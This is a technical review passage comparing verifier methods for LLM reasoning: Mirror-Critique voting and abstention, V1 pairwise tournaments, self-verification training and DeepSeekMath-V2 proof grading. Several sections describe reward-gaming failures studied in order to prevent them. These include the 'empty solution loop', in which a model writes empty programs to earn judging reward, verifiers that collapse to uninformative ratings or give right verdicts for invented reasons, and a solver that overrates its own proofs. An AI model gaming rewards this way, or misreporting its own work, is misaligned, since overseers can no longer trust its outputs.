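The 7B solver gets 23.2% of single attempts right on AIME24 (the 2024 American school competition) and 84.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 easier competition problems. A score w of 0.20 would then mean a probability p of about 0.07 on AIME24 and 0.57 on MATH500. At λ = 1, the system should answer when p is at least 0.5. This corresponds to a score of 0.77 on AIME24 and 0.16 on MATH500, so no single threshold on w could suit both.

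This calculation assumes that the verifier's scores are calibrated, but its reward does not encourage calibration. If a solution has a 70% chance of being correct on the evidence available to the verifier, outputting True every time earns an average reward of 0.7, while outputting True in 70% of critiques earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Training therefore favours unanimous verdicts, with w at 0 or 1. Intermediate scores still occur because the critiques follow different lines of reasoning, but they measure the verifier's consistency and need not match its accuracy.

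A different reward could target either problem. Garg, Tekin and colleagues, in *Calibrated Reasoning*, use GRPO to train a verifier that compares two solutions and gives each a confidence score meant to be calibrated. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) penalises accepting a wrong solution more heavily than rejecting a correct one, whereas Mirror-Critique's reward treats both errors alike. The heavier penalty reduced the verifier's false-positive ratio, but only to about 0.6.

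### Training in one direction

Mirror-Critique trains both the solver and the verifier, but only the verifier's training uses the other model's output. The verifier trains on mistakes made by the same solver whose answers it will judge, which should help it recognise them. The solver's reward doesn't depend on the verifier's verdicts, and its training gives it no information about which of its errors the verifier misses.

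RL Tango is joint in a stronger sense, since it alternates between the two models and rewards its solver both for a correct final answer and for each step the verifier approves. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, let a frozen verifier comment on a solver's attempts during training and reward the solver for its final, revised answer. They started from a Qwen3-8B solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning. Its single-attempt accuracy on hard problems, with no verifier present, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. Most of that gain did not depend on a trained verifier, since a solver that received comments from itself, without verifier training, reached 29.8%.

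Mirror-Critique gets no improvement of this kind, so its verifier cannot raise pass@N. But the solver also cannot learn to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts, and a user can retrain or replace the verifier without changing the solver.

### The vote and the refusal

At test time the solver writes N = 16 solutions and the verifier writes M = 16 critiques of each. Every solution then casts a vote with weight w + 0.15. If n solutions give the same answer and their mean score is w̄, that answer's total is

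n(w̄ + 0.15).

The answer with the highest total wins. The system returns it if w̄ is at least τ and abstains otherwise.

The constant 0.15 keeps some of the majority vote in the rule. If the verifier rejects every solution in every critique, all the weights are equal and the most frequent answer wins. A much larger constant would turn the rule into plain majority voting. With 0.15, a solution that all 16 critiques accept counts about 7.7 times (1.15/0.15) as much as one that all 16 reject.

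The constant also worsens the conflict described earlier between choosing an answer by total score and refusing by mean score. Suppose 13 solutions give answer A and 3 give answer B.

| Answer | Solutions | Score w of each | Total with the constant | Total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 2/16 | 3.58 | 1.63 |
| B | 3 | 15/16 | 3.26 | 2.81 |

Answer A beats answer B by 3.58 to 3.26. A's mean score is 0.125, below the threshold of τ = 0.20 that Yang and colleagues use, so the system abstains. Yet the verifier accepted B's solutions in 45 of 48 critiques.

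Under this rule, the system can fail to return a correct answer even when the verifier makes no errors. If one solution is right and the other 15 share a wrong answer, perfect scores give the right answer 1.15 and the wrong one 15 × 0.15 = 2.25. The system picks the wrong answer, then abstains because that answer's mean score is 0. Abstaining is better than returning the wrong answer, but it discards a correct solution that the verifier had identified. With two correct solutions, the right answer would win by 2.3 to 2.1.

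A simple fix would be to check, before abstaining, whether another answer passes the threshold. In the table, this would return B. The gain would depend on how often such conflicts arise and how often the minority answer is then correct, neither of which can be determined from average scores.

The rule also takes a lot of compute. Each question needs 16 solutions and 256 critiques, 16 for each solution, while the majority vote in the published comparison uses only the 16 solutions. Some evidence from another field suggests that 16 critiques is a sensible number. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) uses repeated votes by a critic to predict whether ideas for machine-learning experiments will work, and the gain from extra votes largely levels off at 16.

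### Accuracy when the system must answer

With τ = 0 the system never abstains, so the weighted vote alone determines its answer. Yang and colleagues tested this setting on AIME24, MATH500, the harder Olympiad set, AMC (an easier American competition) and Minerva (quantitative science problems). They compared it with majority voting and with three scorers from other projects. Math-Shepherd and Skywork are process reward models, which score a solution step by step. CFT is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 50,000 critiques written by GPT-4o. "Cold start only" is Yang and colleagues' own verifier before reinforcement learning.

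| Solver and selection rule | AIME24 | MATH500 | Olympiad | AMC | Minerva | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, single attempt | 11.9 | 75.0 | 39.6 | 44.2 | 31.1 | 49.2 |
| 1.5B, majority vote | 20.0 | 81.1 | 47.5 | 48.6 | 35.5 | 55.7 |
| 1.5B, CFT | 20.0 | 81.3 | 47.2 | 49.8 | 34.9 | 55.6 |
| 1.5B, Math-Shepherd | 20.0 | 81.4 | 47.6 | 48.2 | 35.7 | 55.8 |
| 1.5B, Skywork | 20.0 | 83.4 | 48.9 | 53.0 | 36.0 | 57.3 |
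| 1.5B, cold start only | 16.7 | 82.3 | 46.2 | 50.6 | 34.8 | 55.5 |
| 1.5B, full verifier | 23.3 | 84.0 | 49.5 | 53.0 | 37.9 | 58.2 |
| 7B, single attempt | 23.2 | 84.2 | 46.7 | 57.1 | 38.1 | 57.3 |
| 7B, majority vote | 23.3 | 88.1 | 52.3 | 63.3 | 40.4 | 61.8 |
| 7B, CFT | 25.0 | 87.8 | 52.7 | 63.2 | 38.7 | 61.7 |
| 7B, Math-Shepherd | 26.7 | 88.9 | 52.4 | 62.7 | 40.0 | 62.0 |
| 7B, Skywork | 26.7 | 88.6 | 52.4 | 67.5 | 40.4 | 62.3 |
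| 7B, cold start only | 25.0 | 88.4 | 53.2 | 62.7 | 40.3 | 62.2 |
| 7B, full verifier | 25.0 | 89.1 | 54.1 | 63.9 | 41.2 | 63.0 |

The full verifier has the best overall accuracy with both solver sizes. It beats majority voting by 2.5 percentage points with the small solver and 1.2 with the larger one. The last column shows accuracy across all questions pooled, rather than the average of the five benchmark scores. The published percentages imply a total of 1,560 questions, so these gains come to about 39 and 19 questions.

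The lead over Skywork is smaller, at about 14 and 11 questions. Chance could explain it if exactly one of the two rules was right on enough questions. With the small solver, more than about 50 such questions would put the net difference of 14 within ordinary sampling error.

AIME24 adds almost nothing to the comparison because it has only 30 problems, and the small system's lead of 23.3% to 20.0% is a difference of one problem. With the larger solver, both process reward models score slightly higher than the full verifier on AIME24, and Skywork is ahead by three problems on AMC.

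### What the critiques contributed

Training the verifiers to imitate critiques written with the reference in view, the system's main novelty, barely changed accuracy. After this cold start alone, the small verifier scored 55.5%, below the majority vote's 55.7%, and the larger one gained 0.4 points. Most of the improvement came with reinforcement learning on the verdicts.

Wu and Raghunathan found something similar on a different task, in which a verifier comments on a solution, the solver revises it, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. With Qwen3-8B in both roles, fine-tuning the verifier on the same kind of critiques, written with the reference solution in view, did not improve results. By their account, the verifier learns from text written by a better-informed model, but at test time it has to continue from its own text, which soon drifts away from those examples.

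The successful method had the verifier write its own critique and trained it, at each point in the text, towards the probabilities the same model would assign if given the reference. Combined with a reward for correct verdicts, this training raised the system's final accuracy to as much as twice that achieved with an untrained verifier. At the same acceptance rate, accepted solutions were also three to five times as likely to be correct.

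The two studies differ on reinforcement learning. In Wu and Raghunathan's experiments, rewarding correct verdicts alone helped only marginally, probably in part because their solver has to use the comments. Better comments improved the results even when they replaced the verifier's verdicts with the true ones. In Mirror-Critique, the solver never reads a critique, so only the verdict matters.

The cold start was still necessary because the base model could not produce a usable critique to reinforce. Pan and colleagues also found that a verifier needs to reason before it judges. When they removed extended reasoning from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, its output shrank to a one-sentence verdict within 100 training steps and became less accurate. But none of the baselines in Mirror-Critique repeats the pipeline with critiques written without the reference, so it is unclear whether the reference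 mattered or whether any reasonable critiques would have worked as well. The small verifier may also have benefited from a stronger teacher as well as from the reference, since the critiques it was trained on came from a model almost five times its size.

### Where the honesty score comes from

Yang and colleagues evaluate abstention with the honesty score, which is the average score per question at λ = 1. They report it multiplied by 100.

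A system that never abstains is right on a share A of the questions and wrong on the rest, so its "honesty" score is 2A − 1. It can raise this score just by becoming more accurate, without ever declining to answer. The published scores therefore combine the gain from choosing better answers with the gain from refusing. Subtracting 2A − 1 from a published score leaves the gain from refusing.

| Solver and selection rule | Score if it always answers | Reported score at τ = 0.20 | Effect of refusing |
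|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, majority vote | 11.4 | 11.4 | no refusal rule |
| 1.5B, Math-Shepherd | 11.6 | 11.7 | +0.1 |
| 1.5B, Skywork | 14.6 | 17.6 | +3.0 |
| 1.5B, cold start only | 11.0 | 20.5 | +9.5 |
| 1.5B, full verifier | 16.4 | 32.7 | +16.3 |
| 7B, majority vote | 23.6 | 23.6 | no refusal rule |
| 7B, Math-Shepherd | 24.0 | 23.9 | −0.1 |
| 7B, Skywork | 24.6 | 27.4 | +2.8 |
| 7B, cold start only | 24.4 | 30.2 | +5.8 |
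| 7B, full verifier | 26.0 | 31.3 | +5.3 |

With the small solver, Mirror-Critique scores 21.3 points more than majority voting. Better selection accounts for 5.0 of these points and refusing to answer for the other 16.3. With the larger solver the lead is 7.7 points, of which 2.4 come from selection and 5.3 from refusing.

At this threshold, reinforcement learning did not make refusal more useful for the 7B verifier, which gained 5.8 points from refusing before the training and 5.3 after it. Its slightly higher final score after reinforcement learning therefore comes entirely from more accurate selection. The small verifier, by contrast, gained far more from refusing after reinforcement learning than before.

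The small system also has a higher honesty score than the large one, 32.7 against 31.3, although its accuracy is almost five points lower. The large system might do better at another threshold, or its wrong answers might be harder for its verifier to detect. Results at a single threshold are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The results for each benchmark fit the earlier calculation about balanced training data.

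| Benchmark | 1.5B, majority vote | 1.5B, always answers | 1.5B, with refusal | 7B, majority vote | 7B, always answers | 7B, with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | −60.0 | −53.4 | −13.3 | −53.4 | −50.0 | −26.7 |
| MATH500 | 62.2 | 68.0 | 71.6 | 76.2 | 78.2 | 78.0 |
| Olympiad | −5.0 | −1.0 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 17.4 |
| AMC | −2.8 | 6.0 | 30.1 | 26.6 | 27.8 | 33.7 |
| Minerva | −29.0 | −24.2 | −5.2 | −19.2 | −17.6 | −14.3 |

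On MATH500, where the 7B solver is usually right, its refusals discard about as many correct answers as wrong ones. A threshold of 0.20 is too lenient on AIME24 and Minerva, where both full systems (the "with refusal" columns) still score below zero, which is worse than refusing every question.

### The baselines had little chance to refuse

Majority voting could abstain by using the winning answer's share of the 16 votes as a confidence signal. For example, a system could refuse whenever fewer than half of the solutions agree, without extra computation. Yang and colleagues state that majority voting has no mechanism for abstaining and report its score without one.

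This omission is serious because vote share tends to be informative. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found it more informative than models' stated confidence or signals read from their internal activations. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses a related confidence signal, the share of different models that agree on an answer, to decide when to abstain.

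With the 7B solver, the majority vote is wrong on about 596 of the 1,560 questions. Such a rule would match Mirror-Critique's 31.3 if it refused 200 questions and the vote would have been wrong on 160 of them. That seems achievable for answers that win with few votes. To match Mirror-Critique with the small solver, the rule would have to refuse something like 500 questions, and the vote would have to be wrong on 416 of them, which is much harder. In a fair comparison, Mirror-Critique is therefore more likely to keep its advantage with the small solver than with the 7B solver.

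A verifier can catch some wrong answers that vote share misses. Pan and colleagues trained solvers to agree with their own majority vote and tried discarding questions on which the winning answer had a small share. The filter helped at first but stopped working as the solvers' answers grew more uniform, because it could not detect wrong answers that most samples shared. Their trained verifier still rejected about 40% of the wrong solutions on questions where the winner's share was above the cutoff. Mirror-Critique's solver learned from reference answers rather than its own votes, so its samples may agree on a wrong answer less often.

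The process reward models were at a different disadvantage. Yang and colleagues applied τ = 0.20 to every scorer, although a score of 0.20 from Math-Shepherd need not mean the same as one from a verifier that counts critiques. Math-Shepherd's honesty scores are almost exactly what it would get by answering everything, so the threshold can hardly have affected it. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that process reward models tend to overestimate the chance of success when the solver is weak, so their scores might rarely fall below a low threshold. A fair test would set a threshold for each scorer on separate labelled questions.

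Yang and colleagues also raise τ gradually and plot the honesty score against accuracy for the full verifier, the cold-start verifier and Skywork. At equal accuracy, the full verifier has the highest honesty score, so it returns fewer wrong answers for the same number of right ones. This comparison supports the verifier better than the scores at τ = 0.20 do, because it does not depend on how each scorer's numbers are scaled. The plot does not include a majority vote with a refusal rule.

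The tables also omit coverage, and the honesty score cannot replace it because systems with different coverage can have the same score. A system with 50 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 40 abstentions scores 40, as does one with 65 right, 25 wrong and 10 abstentions, but their selective risks are 17% and 28%. Coverage could be calculated as 2A − H, where A is the accuracy after abstentions and H is the honesty score, both as shares of all questions, but the tables give accuracy only for τ = 0.

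Before any refusals, the small system had about 908 right answers and 652 wrong ones. According to the published totals, it had about 510 more right answers than wrong ones after refusals. The tables are compatible with two extremes, though both are unrealistic. At one extreme, the system refused 254 questions, all of which it would have got wrong, and answered 84% of the test. At the other, it refused every question it would have got wrong and many it would have got right, and answered only 33%. At λ = 3, it would score −18 in the first case and +33 in the second.

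## V1, a model trained to solve problems and to compare its own solutions

Mirror-Critique trains its verifier on recorded solutions from a solver that has already been trained. A single model can instead learn both roles in the same run, so it practises verification on the solutions it currently writes. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by having the model compare two of its own solutions side by side and rate both. Earlier systems had the model judge one solution at a time.

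### Judging one solution at a time

In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two models, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. Each batch mixed mathematics problems with verification tasks, in which the model read one of its own solutions, reasoned about it and ended with Yes or No. The verification tasks came from a buffer that kept only solutions from the last 60 training steps, because older solutions would train the verifier on mistakes that the solver no longer made.

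Correct solutions soon outnumbered wrong ones, the reverse of the imbalance that made Mirror-Critique's verifier reject everything. Zhang and colleagues therefore scale the reward for a correct verdict. If 6 of the 8 solutions to a problem are correct, the verifier gets 0.5 for accepting a correct one and 1.5 for rejecting a wrong one. It then gets the same total reward of 3 whether it accepts all eight (6 × 0.5) or rejects all eight (2 × 1.5). But GRPO compares several verdicts on the same solution, and the correct ones all have the same multiplier, so dividing by the group's standard deviation, as the published formula does, largely cancels the scaling. In the experiments, the scaled reward clearly improved the 7B verifier and helped the 1.5B one much less.

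At test time, each solution's vote has weight 1 + ks, where s is the probability the model gives to Yes and k is a constant. With 16 samples, weighted voting with the 7B model was more accurate than majority voting on MATH500 (87.2% against 86.0%) but less accurate on AIME25 (19.0% against 21.7%). With the 1.5B model, it was more accurate on AIME24 (57.7% against 52.0%).

The smaller model used k = 0.1, so a fully trusted solution counts as 1.1 votes. With 16 samples, the extra 0.1 can only break ties, since seven trusted solutions total 7.7 votes and lose to eight untrusted ones. k = 0.03 can also only break ties, so it should pick the same answers from the same samples. Yet the published MATH500 scores are 93.6% for k = 0.1 and 92.6% for k = 0.03. Presumably the samples differed, which suggests that differences of about a point on this benchmark mean little.

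The 1.5B model was also poor at judging its solutions to hard problems. It judged 56.7% of its AIME24 solutions correctly, but it solved only 43.0% of those problems, so rejecting every solution would have been correct about as often.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Solving to Verifying*, put both roles into one objective, which they call GRPO-Verif:

J = J_solve + 0.2 × J_verify.

For each question, the model writes eight solutions and one verdict on each. A correct solution or verdict earns +1, a wrong one −1 and an unusable one −1.5. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way had an average verification accuracy of 37.1%, compared with 32.9% under ordinary GRPO. Its solving accuracy was almost the same, at 38.5% compared with 38.4%.

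An average verification accuracy of 37.1% is low for a question with two possible answers. On the four benchmarks it was 40.0%, 60.7%, 19.9% and 27.8%, close to the solving accuracy of 45.0%, 63.2%, 18.8% and 26.8%. A verifier that accepts nearly everything would produce this pattern, because it would be right about as often as the solver. Most of the gain in verification accuracy comes from AMC23, a set of 40 problems, where it rose from 25% to 40%.

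### Does learning one role improve the other?

Wang and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO, which rewards only solving, raised verification accuracy from 16.2% to 32.9%. But a verifier that accepts most solutions becomes more accurate whenever the solver improves, even if it gets no better at judging them. A test needs a fixed set of solutions to separate better judging from better solving.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, ran such a test with solutions from another model. They trained three Qwen2.5 models either only to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. The training for judging used equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the figures for solving are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

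| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training models to solve problems did not reliably improve their judging, and it made the 3B model a worse judge. Models trained only to judge solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and wrote less. The 7B model trained to judge used about 1,150 tokens (pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 4,460 for the one trained to solve.

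Training to solve may have added little here, so this doesn't show that judging teaches a model as much as solving does. With majority voting, the untrained 1.5B model scored 52.2% on MATH500, and training raised this to only 54.2% (solving) or 55.2% (judging). On AIME25, the 7B model trained to solve also clearly outscored the one trained to judge, 18.1% to 11.7%.

Chen and colleagues then trained the 7B model on both solving and judging. It reached 40.3% when they alternated between phases of each, but 37.2% when they mixed both in every step, as Zhang and colleagues do, which was less than with training on solving alone. V1 also mixes the two in every step, but its model compares solutions instead of judging them one at a time.

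### A tournament between solutions

V1 has two parts, a selection rule called V1-Infer, which works with any model, and a training method called V1-PairRL.

The selection rule compares solutions in pairs because a model that rates them one at a time from 1 to 10 often gives most of them a 10. In one programming problem that Singh and colleagues describe, only 4 of 16 candidates were correct, but the model gave 12 candidates a 10, and 9 of those were wrong. The candidate chosen from those 12 was too slow to pass the tests. When the same model compared candidates in pairs, it picked a correct one.

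In each comparison, the model reads two solutions and rates each from 1 to 10. The higher-rated solution wins, and the comparison gets a weight equal to the difference in ratings divided by 9, but never less than 0.1. A candidate's score μ is its weighted share of wins, with a tie counting as half a win. Suppose a candidate beats one opponent 9 to 3 and loses to another 6 to 7. The weights are 0.67 and 0.11, so μ = 0.67/0.78 = 0.86, although the candidate won only one of its two comparisons.

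Comparing every pair among 16 candidates would take 120 comparisons, while V1-Infer uses 16, 32 or 48. It first compares every candidate with at least two others, starting with random pairs. It then ranks the candidates by μ and compares those with similar scores, preferring pairs it has not yet compared. The order of these candidates is still uncertain, while comparing a strong candidate with a weak one would mostly confirm the ranking. Chess tournaments use the same pairing method, known as the Swiss system. With OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench-v6, a set of 131 programming problems, 48 comparisons gave 76.3% accuracy, against 72.5% with random pairs, a difference of five problems.

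### How much comparing improves selection

With 16 candidates per problem, the tournament beat single ratings in programming and mathematics. On CodeContests, which has 165 programming problems, GPT-OSS-20B rose from 66.1% to 73.3% and Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 39.4% to 46.1%. On LiveCodeBench-v5, they gained 8.6 and 4.3 points respectively. The largest gain was 10 points, or three of 30 problems, for GPT-OSS-20B on HMMT, a mathematics competition.

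Singh and colleagues also tested the rule on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 reported bugs in real software. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight fixes for each bug and then judged them without running any code. The first fix worked for 26.3% of the bugs, the fix with the highest individual rating for 28.3%, and the fix chosen by the tournament for 33.3%.

Comparisons can also rank a wrong solution above a correct one. In one case, the model was choosing between a short, correct repair and an elaborate one that introduced new errors, and it preferred the elaborate one. In another, all 16 candidates scored 10 when rated individually, and the tournament ranked the only correct one last.

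The tournament uses up to three comparisons per candidate, while the baseline rates each candidate once. To match the number of model calls, Singh and colleagues gave the baseline 32 candidates instead of 16. At 64 calls, Qwen3-4B-Instruct averaged about 33% on the programming sets with single ratings and 45% with the tournament. They did not use the extra calls to rate the same candidates repeatedly, as Mirror-Critique does with its 16 critiques. Averaging repeated ratings might separate some of the candidates that all received a 10. The mathematics results also lack a comparison with majority voting.

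Extra calls can also be used for recursive self-aggregation, in which the model repeatedly writes new solutions from groups of four old ones. On LiveCodeBench, pass@N fell with every round because correct solutions that few candidates shared were lost. A tournament leaves the candidates unchanged, so pass@N stays the same. Singh and colleagues also combined the two methods, keeping the best eight of 16 candidates after every second round, and reached 93.3% on the 2025 AIME.

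### Training the solver and the comparisons together

V1-PairRL trains Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 150 steps on 24,000 programming problems. In each step, the model writes four solutions to a problem, and a program runs them against tests. A solution scores 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. The model then compares pairs of these same solutions. The training objective gives equal weight to solving and comparing. Results were worse on every benchmark when Singh and colleagues instead used pairs of solutions the model had written before training.

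The reward for a comparison is the average of the rewards for its two ratings. Let v be a solution's rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A rating earns 1 − |v − y| if v is within 0.2 of y, and 0 otherwise. For example, rating a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.3 earns (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45. Lowering the second rating to 0.1 raises the reward to 0.9.

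The cutoff at 0.2 gives a rating of 0.5 no reward, which prevents what Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse. Without it, the verifier learned to rate every solution about 0.5, which is never very wrong but gives no information. This was not the best policy even without the cutoff. If a solution has probability p of being correct, the average reward for a rating v is (1 − p) + (2p − 1)v, so a verifier with any ability to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions does better with ratings of 0 or 1. If it has no such ability (p = 0.5), all ratings have the same average reward, and rating 0.5 only removes the variation in reward.

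The other collapse, the "empty solution loop", can occur because the same model writes the solutions and earns rewards for judging them. Empty programs are easy to recognise as wrong, so a model that writes two of them and rates both near 0 earns nearly the full comparison reward. Singh and colleagues therefore train only on pairs with at least one correct solution. If all four solutions are wrong, the question produces no comparisons, and writing empty programs earns nothing.

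### Better first answers more than better selection

The table gives V1-PairRL's lead over two baselines in percentage points, as Singh and colleagues reported it at a 2026 conference. The first baseline is ordinary reinforcement learning with eight solutions per problem, where V1-PairRL uses four solutions and four comparisons. The second is V1-PointRL, which trains the same model to solve problems and to rate single solutions.

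| Benchmark | First answer, over ordinary RL | After a tournament for both, over ordinary RL | After selection, over V1-PointRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench-v5 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 6.7 |
| CodeContests | 8.7 | 8.9 | 7.3 |

The model's first answers improved even though it trained on half as many solutions. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that learning to judge solutions can help a model solve problems.

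The jointly trained model's lead after a tournament is almost the same as its lead in first answers. Joint training therefore made the solver better but changed the benefit of selection by only +0.7, −0.8 and +0.2 points. A better solver leaves less room for selection to help, so the comparisons may still have become somewhat more accurate.

The models in the last column differ in both training and selection method, since V1-PairRL selects by tournament and V1-PointRL by single ratings. Before this training, the tournament had already beaten single ratings with the same model by 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench-v5 and 6.7 on CodeContests, so most of V1-PairRL's lead in that column could come from the selection method. V1-PairRL's lead of about 6 points in first answers on CodeContests is better evidence for training on comparisons, because first answers involve no selection.

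### A tournament always has a winner

In the problem about Jeff and Brad's 100 dollars, suppose the solver writes only two solutions, with the wrong answers 100 and 400. The verifier rates the first 4 and the second 1, because Jeff cannot get more than the whole sum. The first solution wins its only comparison, so μ = 1. If the answers had been 80 and 100, with ratings of 10 and 3, the correct answer, 80, would also have had μ = 1. A threshold on μ cannot separate these two cases, because μ ranks a solution against the other candidates and doesn't estimate its chance of being correct.

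The ratings do differ, at 4 and 10. A system could abstain when the winner's ratings are low, but V1-Infer uses only which solution won and by how much. Singh and colleagues report no abstention results or measure of calibration. They call the pairwise ratings calibrated, but their evidence is that the tournament selects better answers.

The training reward also makes the ratings less suitable for deciding when to refuse because, like Mirror-Critique's, it favours extreme scores. A solution that is 55% likely to be correct should get the same top rating as one that is 99% likely, so a user who wants a threshold of 75% cannot use the ratings to separate them.

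Leaving out pairs of wrong solutions also means that if one solution in a training pair is wrong, the other must be correct. A verifier can therefore learn to rate a solution highly just because it has found an error in the other. This shortcut fails in every comparison when all the candidates are wrong, which is when the system should abstain. Singh and colleagues did not test whether their model learned it.

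### A pairwise verifier that can reject both

Garg and colleagues also train a verifier on pairs of solutions, but they include pairs in which both are wrong. Their Explanatory Verifier is a separate copy of Qwen3-8B, trained on solutions that the original model had already written. The verifier's reward cannot change those solutions, so the empty solution loop cannot arise.

The verifier explains its judgement and rates each solution from 0 to 10. The reward first turns a rating v into a probability,

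p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v,

and then gives log p̂ if the solution is correct and log(1 − p̂) if it is wrong. The average reward is highest when p̂ equals the true probability, as long as that lies between 0.1 and 0.9. A solution with a 70% chance of being correct should get a rating of 7.5, whereas V1's reward favours the maximum. A threshold of τ = 0.75 corresponds to a rating of about 8.1. A rating of 10 covers every probability from 0.9 upwards, so these ratings cannot support the thresholds above 0.9 that a penalty greater than 9 requires.

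Allowing middling ratings can lead a verifier to overuse them. When Garg and colleagues added programming problems to the training, the ratings gathered around 5, much like V1's safe bet. Under this reward, 5 is the right rating for a verifier that cannot tell whether a solution is correct. They responded by allowing longer reasoning, encouraging more varied outputs and removing the hardest problems. Removing those problems may make the ratings less reliable on hard problems, where refusal matters most.

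Before training, the model gave almost everything a high rating. After training, it was more accurate on every kind of pair in a held-out set of 294, including pairs of two wrong solutions. Garg and colleagues emphasise pairs in which both candidates are wrong in the same way. Majority voting fails on such pairs, and so would the safeguard Kalai and colleagues tested, which returns an answer whenever two attempts agree.

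The evidence for calibration is weaker. After training, ratings on the 2024 AIME separated correct from incorrect solutions more clearly and varied less. But a verifier that gave only 0s and 10s could also separate correct and incorrect solutions well while being far too confident. A test of calibration would check whether about 74% of the solutions rated 8 are correct, as the formula implies.

Garg and colleagues use the ratings to decide when the solver should try again. The solver writes two candidates, and if the verifier judges both wrong, the solver writes more until one passes or it reaches the limit. This method was more accurate than majority voting when there were few candidates, and about as accurate with fewer tokens when there were many. With solutions from the larger Qwen3-32B, the method reached 77% on the 2025 AIME using three quarters of the tokens that majority voting needed.

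This procedure could be made to abstain by returning no answer when the verifier rejects every candidate. But each new attempt is another chance to accept a wrong answer. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions and its errors are independent, it will accept at least one of eight wrong candidates with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The acceptance threshold would therefore have to depend on the number of attempts as well as the penalty for an error.

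## DeepSeekMath-V2, a prover rewarded for grading its own proofs truthfully

The systems described so far train on problems with a final answer or a set of tests, so a program can check whether a solution is right. Proofs can't be checked this way, because a proof can reach a true conclusion through a false step. Majority voting doesn't work either, because two valid proofs of the same theorem can use entirely different arguments.

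*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them itself. DeepSeek, the company that introduced GRPO, built the system from its general model DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A verifier first learns from human grades and then supplies the rewards for training a solver, whose new proofs become training data for the next verifier.

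### Grading a proof with three scores

The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score. A score of 1 means the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 means the argument is sound but has minor errors or missing details, and 0 means the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap. A proof that cites a published result without proving it cannot get 1.

For training data, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first drafts were short and full of errors. Mathematicians then scored a random sample. If the mathematician's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the verifier earns

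1 − |s′ − s|,

provided its response has the required format. For a fatally flawed proof, a score of 0 earns 1, a score of 0.5 earns 0.5 and a score of 1 earns nothing.

### Invented faults and the meta-verifier

This reward doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose step 7 of a proof divides by a quantity that may be zero, and the mathematician gives the proof 0. A verifier earns the full reward if it also gives 0, even if it objects only to step 3, which is valid. A solver that followed this advice would change a correct step and leave the error in place. The filter in Mirror-Critique has the same weakness, since it keeps every critique that ends in the right verdict.

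Shao and colleagues added a second check called meta-verification. Mathematicians graded the verifier's analyses 0, 0.5 or 1, based on whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They then trained a meta-verifier to predict these grades and multiplied the verifier's reward by the predicted grade, so that a correct score given for an invented reason gets little or no reward.

On held-out proofs, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores were as accurate as before. The meta-verifier graded the analyses, and the verifier had trained to get high grades from it, so some of the increase may come from fitting the meta-verifier's grading rather than from better analyses. Even if the whole increase is real, the verifier became better at explaining its scores but not at telling good proofs from bad ones. A threshold for abstention uses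 only the scores, so the improvement doesn't directly help with abstention.

Other verifiers also reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 888 machine-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, in which experts had marked the errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a later general model from the same company, rejected 70.6% of the invalid proofs, but the figure fell to 55.8% when its explanation also had to agree with the experts' notes. Across all models tested, this requirement lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.3 percentage points.

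The same model accepted 78.1% of the valid proofs. By the odds formula used earlier, one acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by 78.1/29.4, or about 2.7. That would raise a 50% chance of being valid to 73%, still below a threshold of 75%. The test proofs are harder to judge than most, because Kong and colleagues chose proofs on which another model's repeated checks disagreed.

### A reward for the proof and for its self-assessment

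At first, the solver's reward was the verifier's score for its proof. Shao and colleagues then asked the solver to write a proof and judge it in the same response. The solver tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

They therefore made the self-assessment part of the reward. After each proof, the solver writes an analysis in the verifier's format and gives its own score s′. The verifier scores the proof at s, and meta-verification gives the self-analysis a grade m. The solver earns

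R = 0.76s + 0.24(1 − |s′ − s|)m,

or nothing if the format is wrong. The table gives the reward when the self-analysis is faithful, so that m = 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Solver rates it 0 | Solver rates it 0.5 | Solver rates it 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

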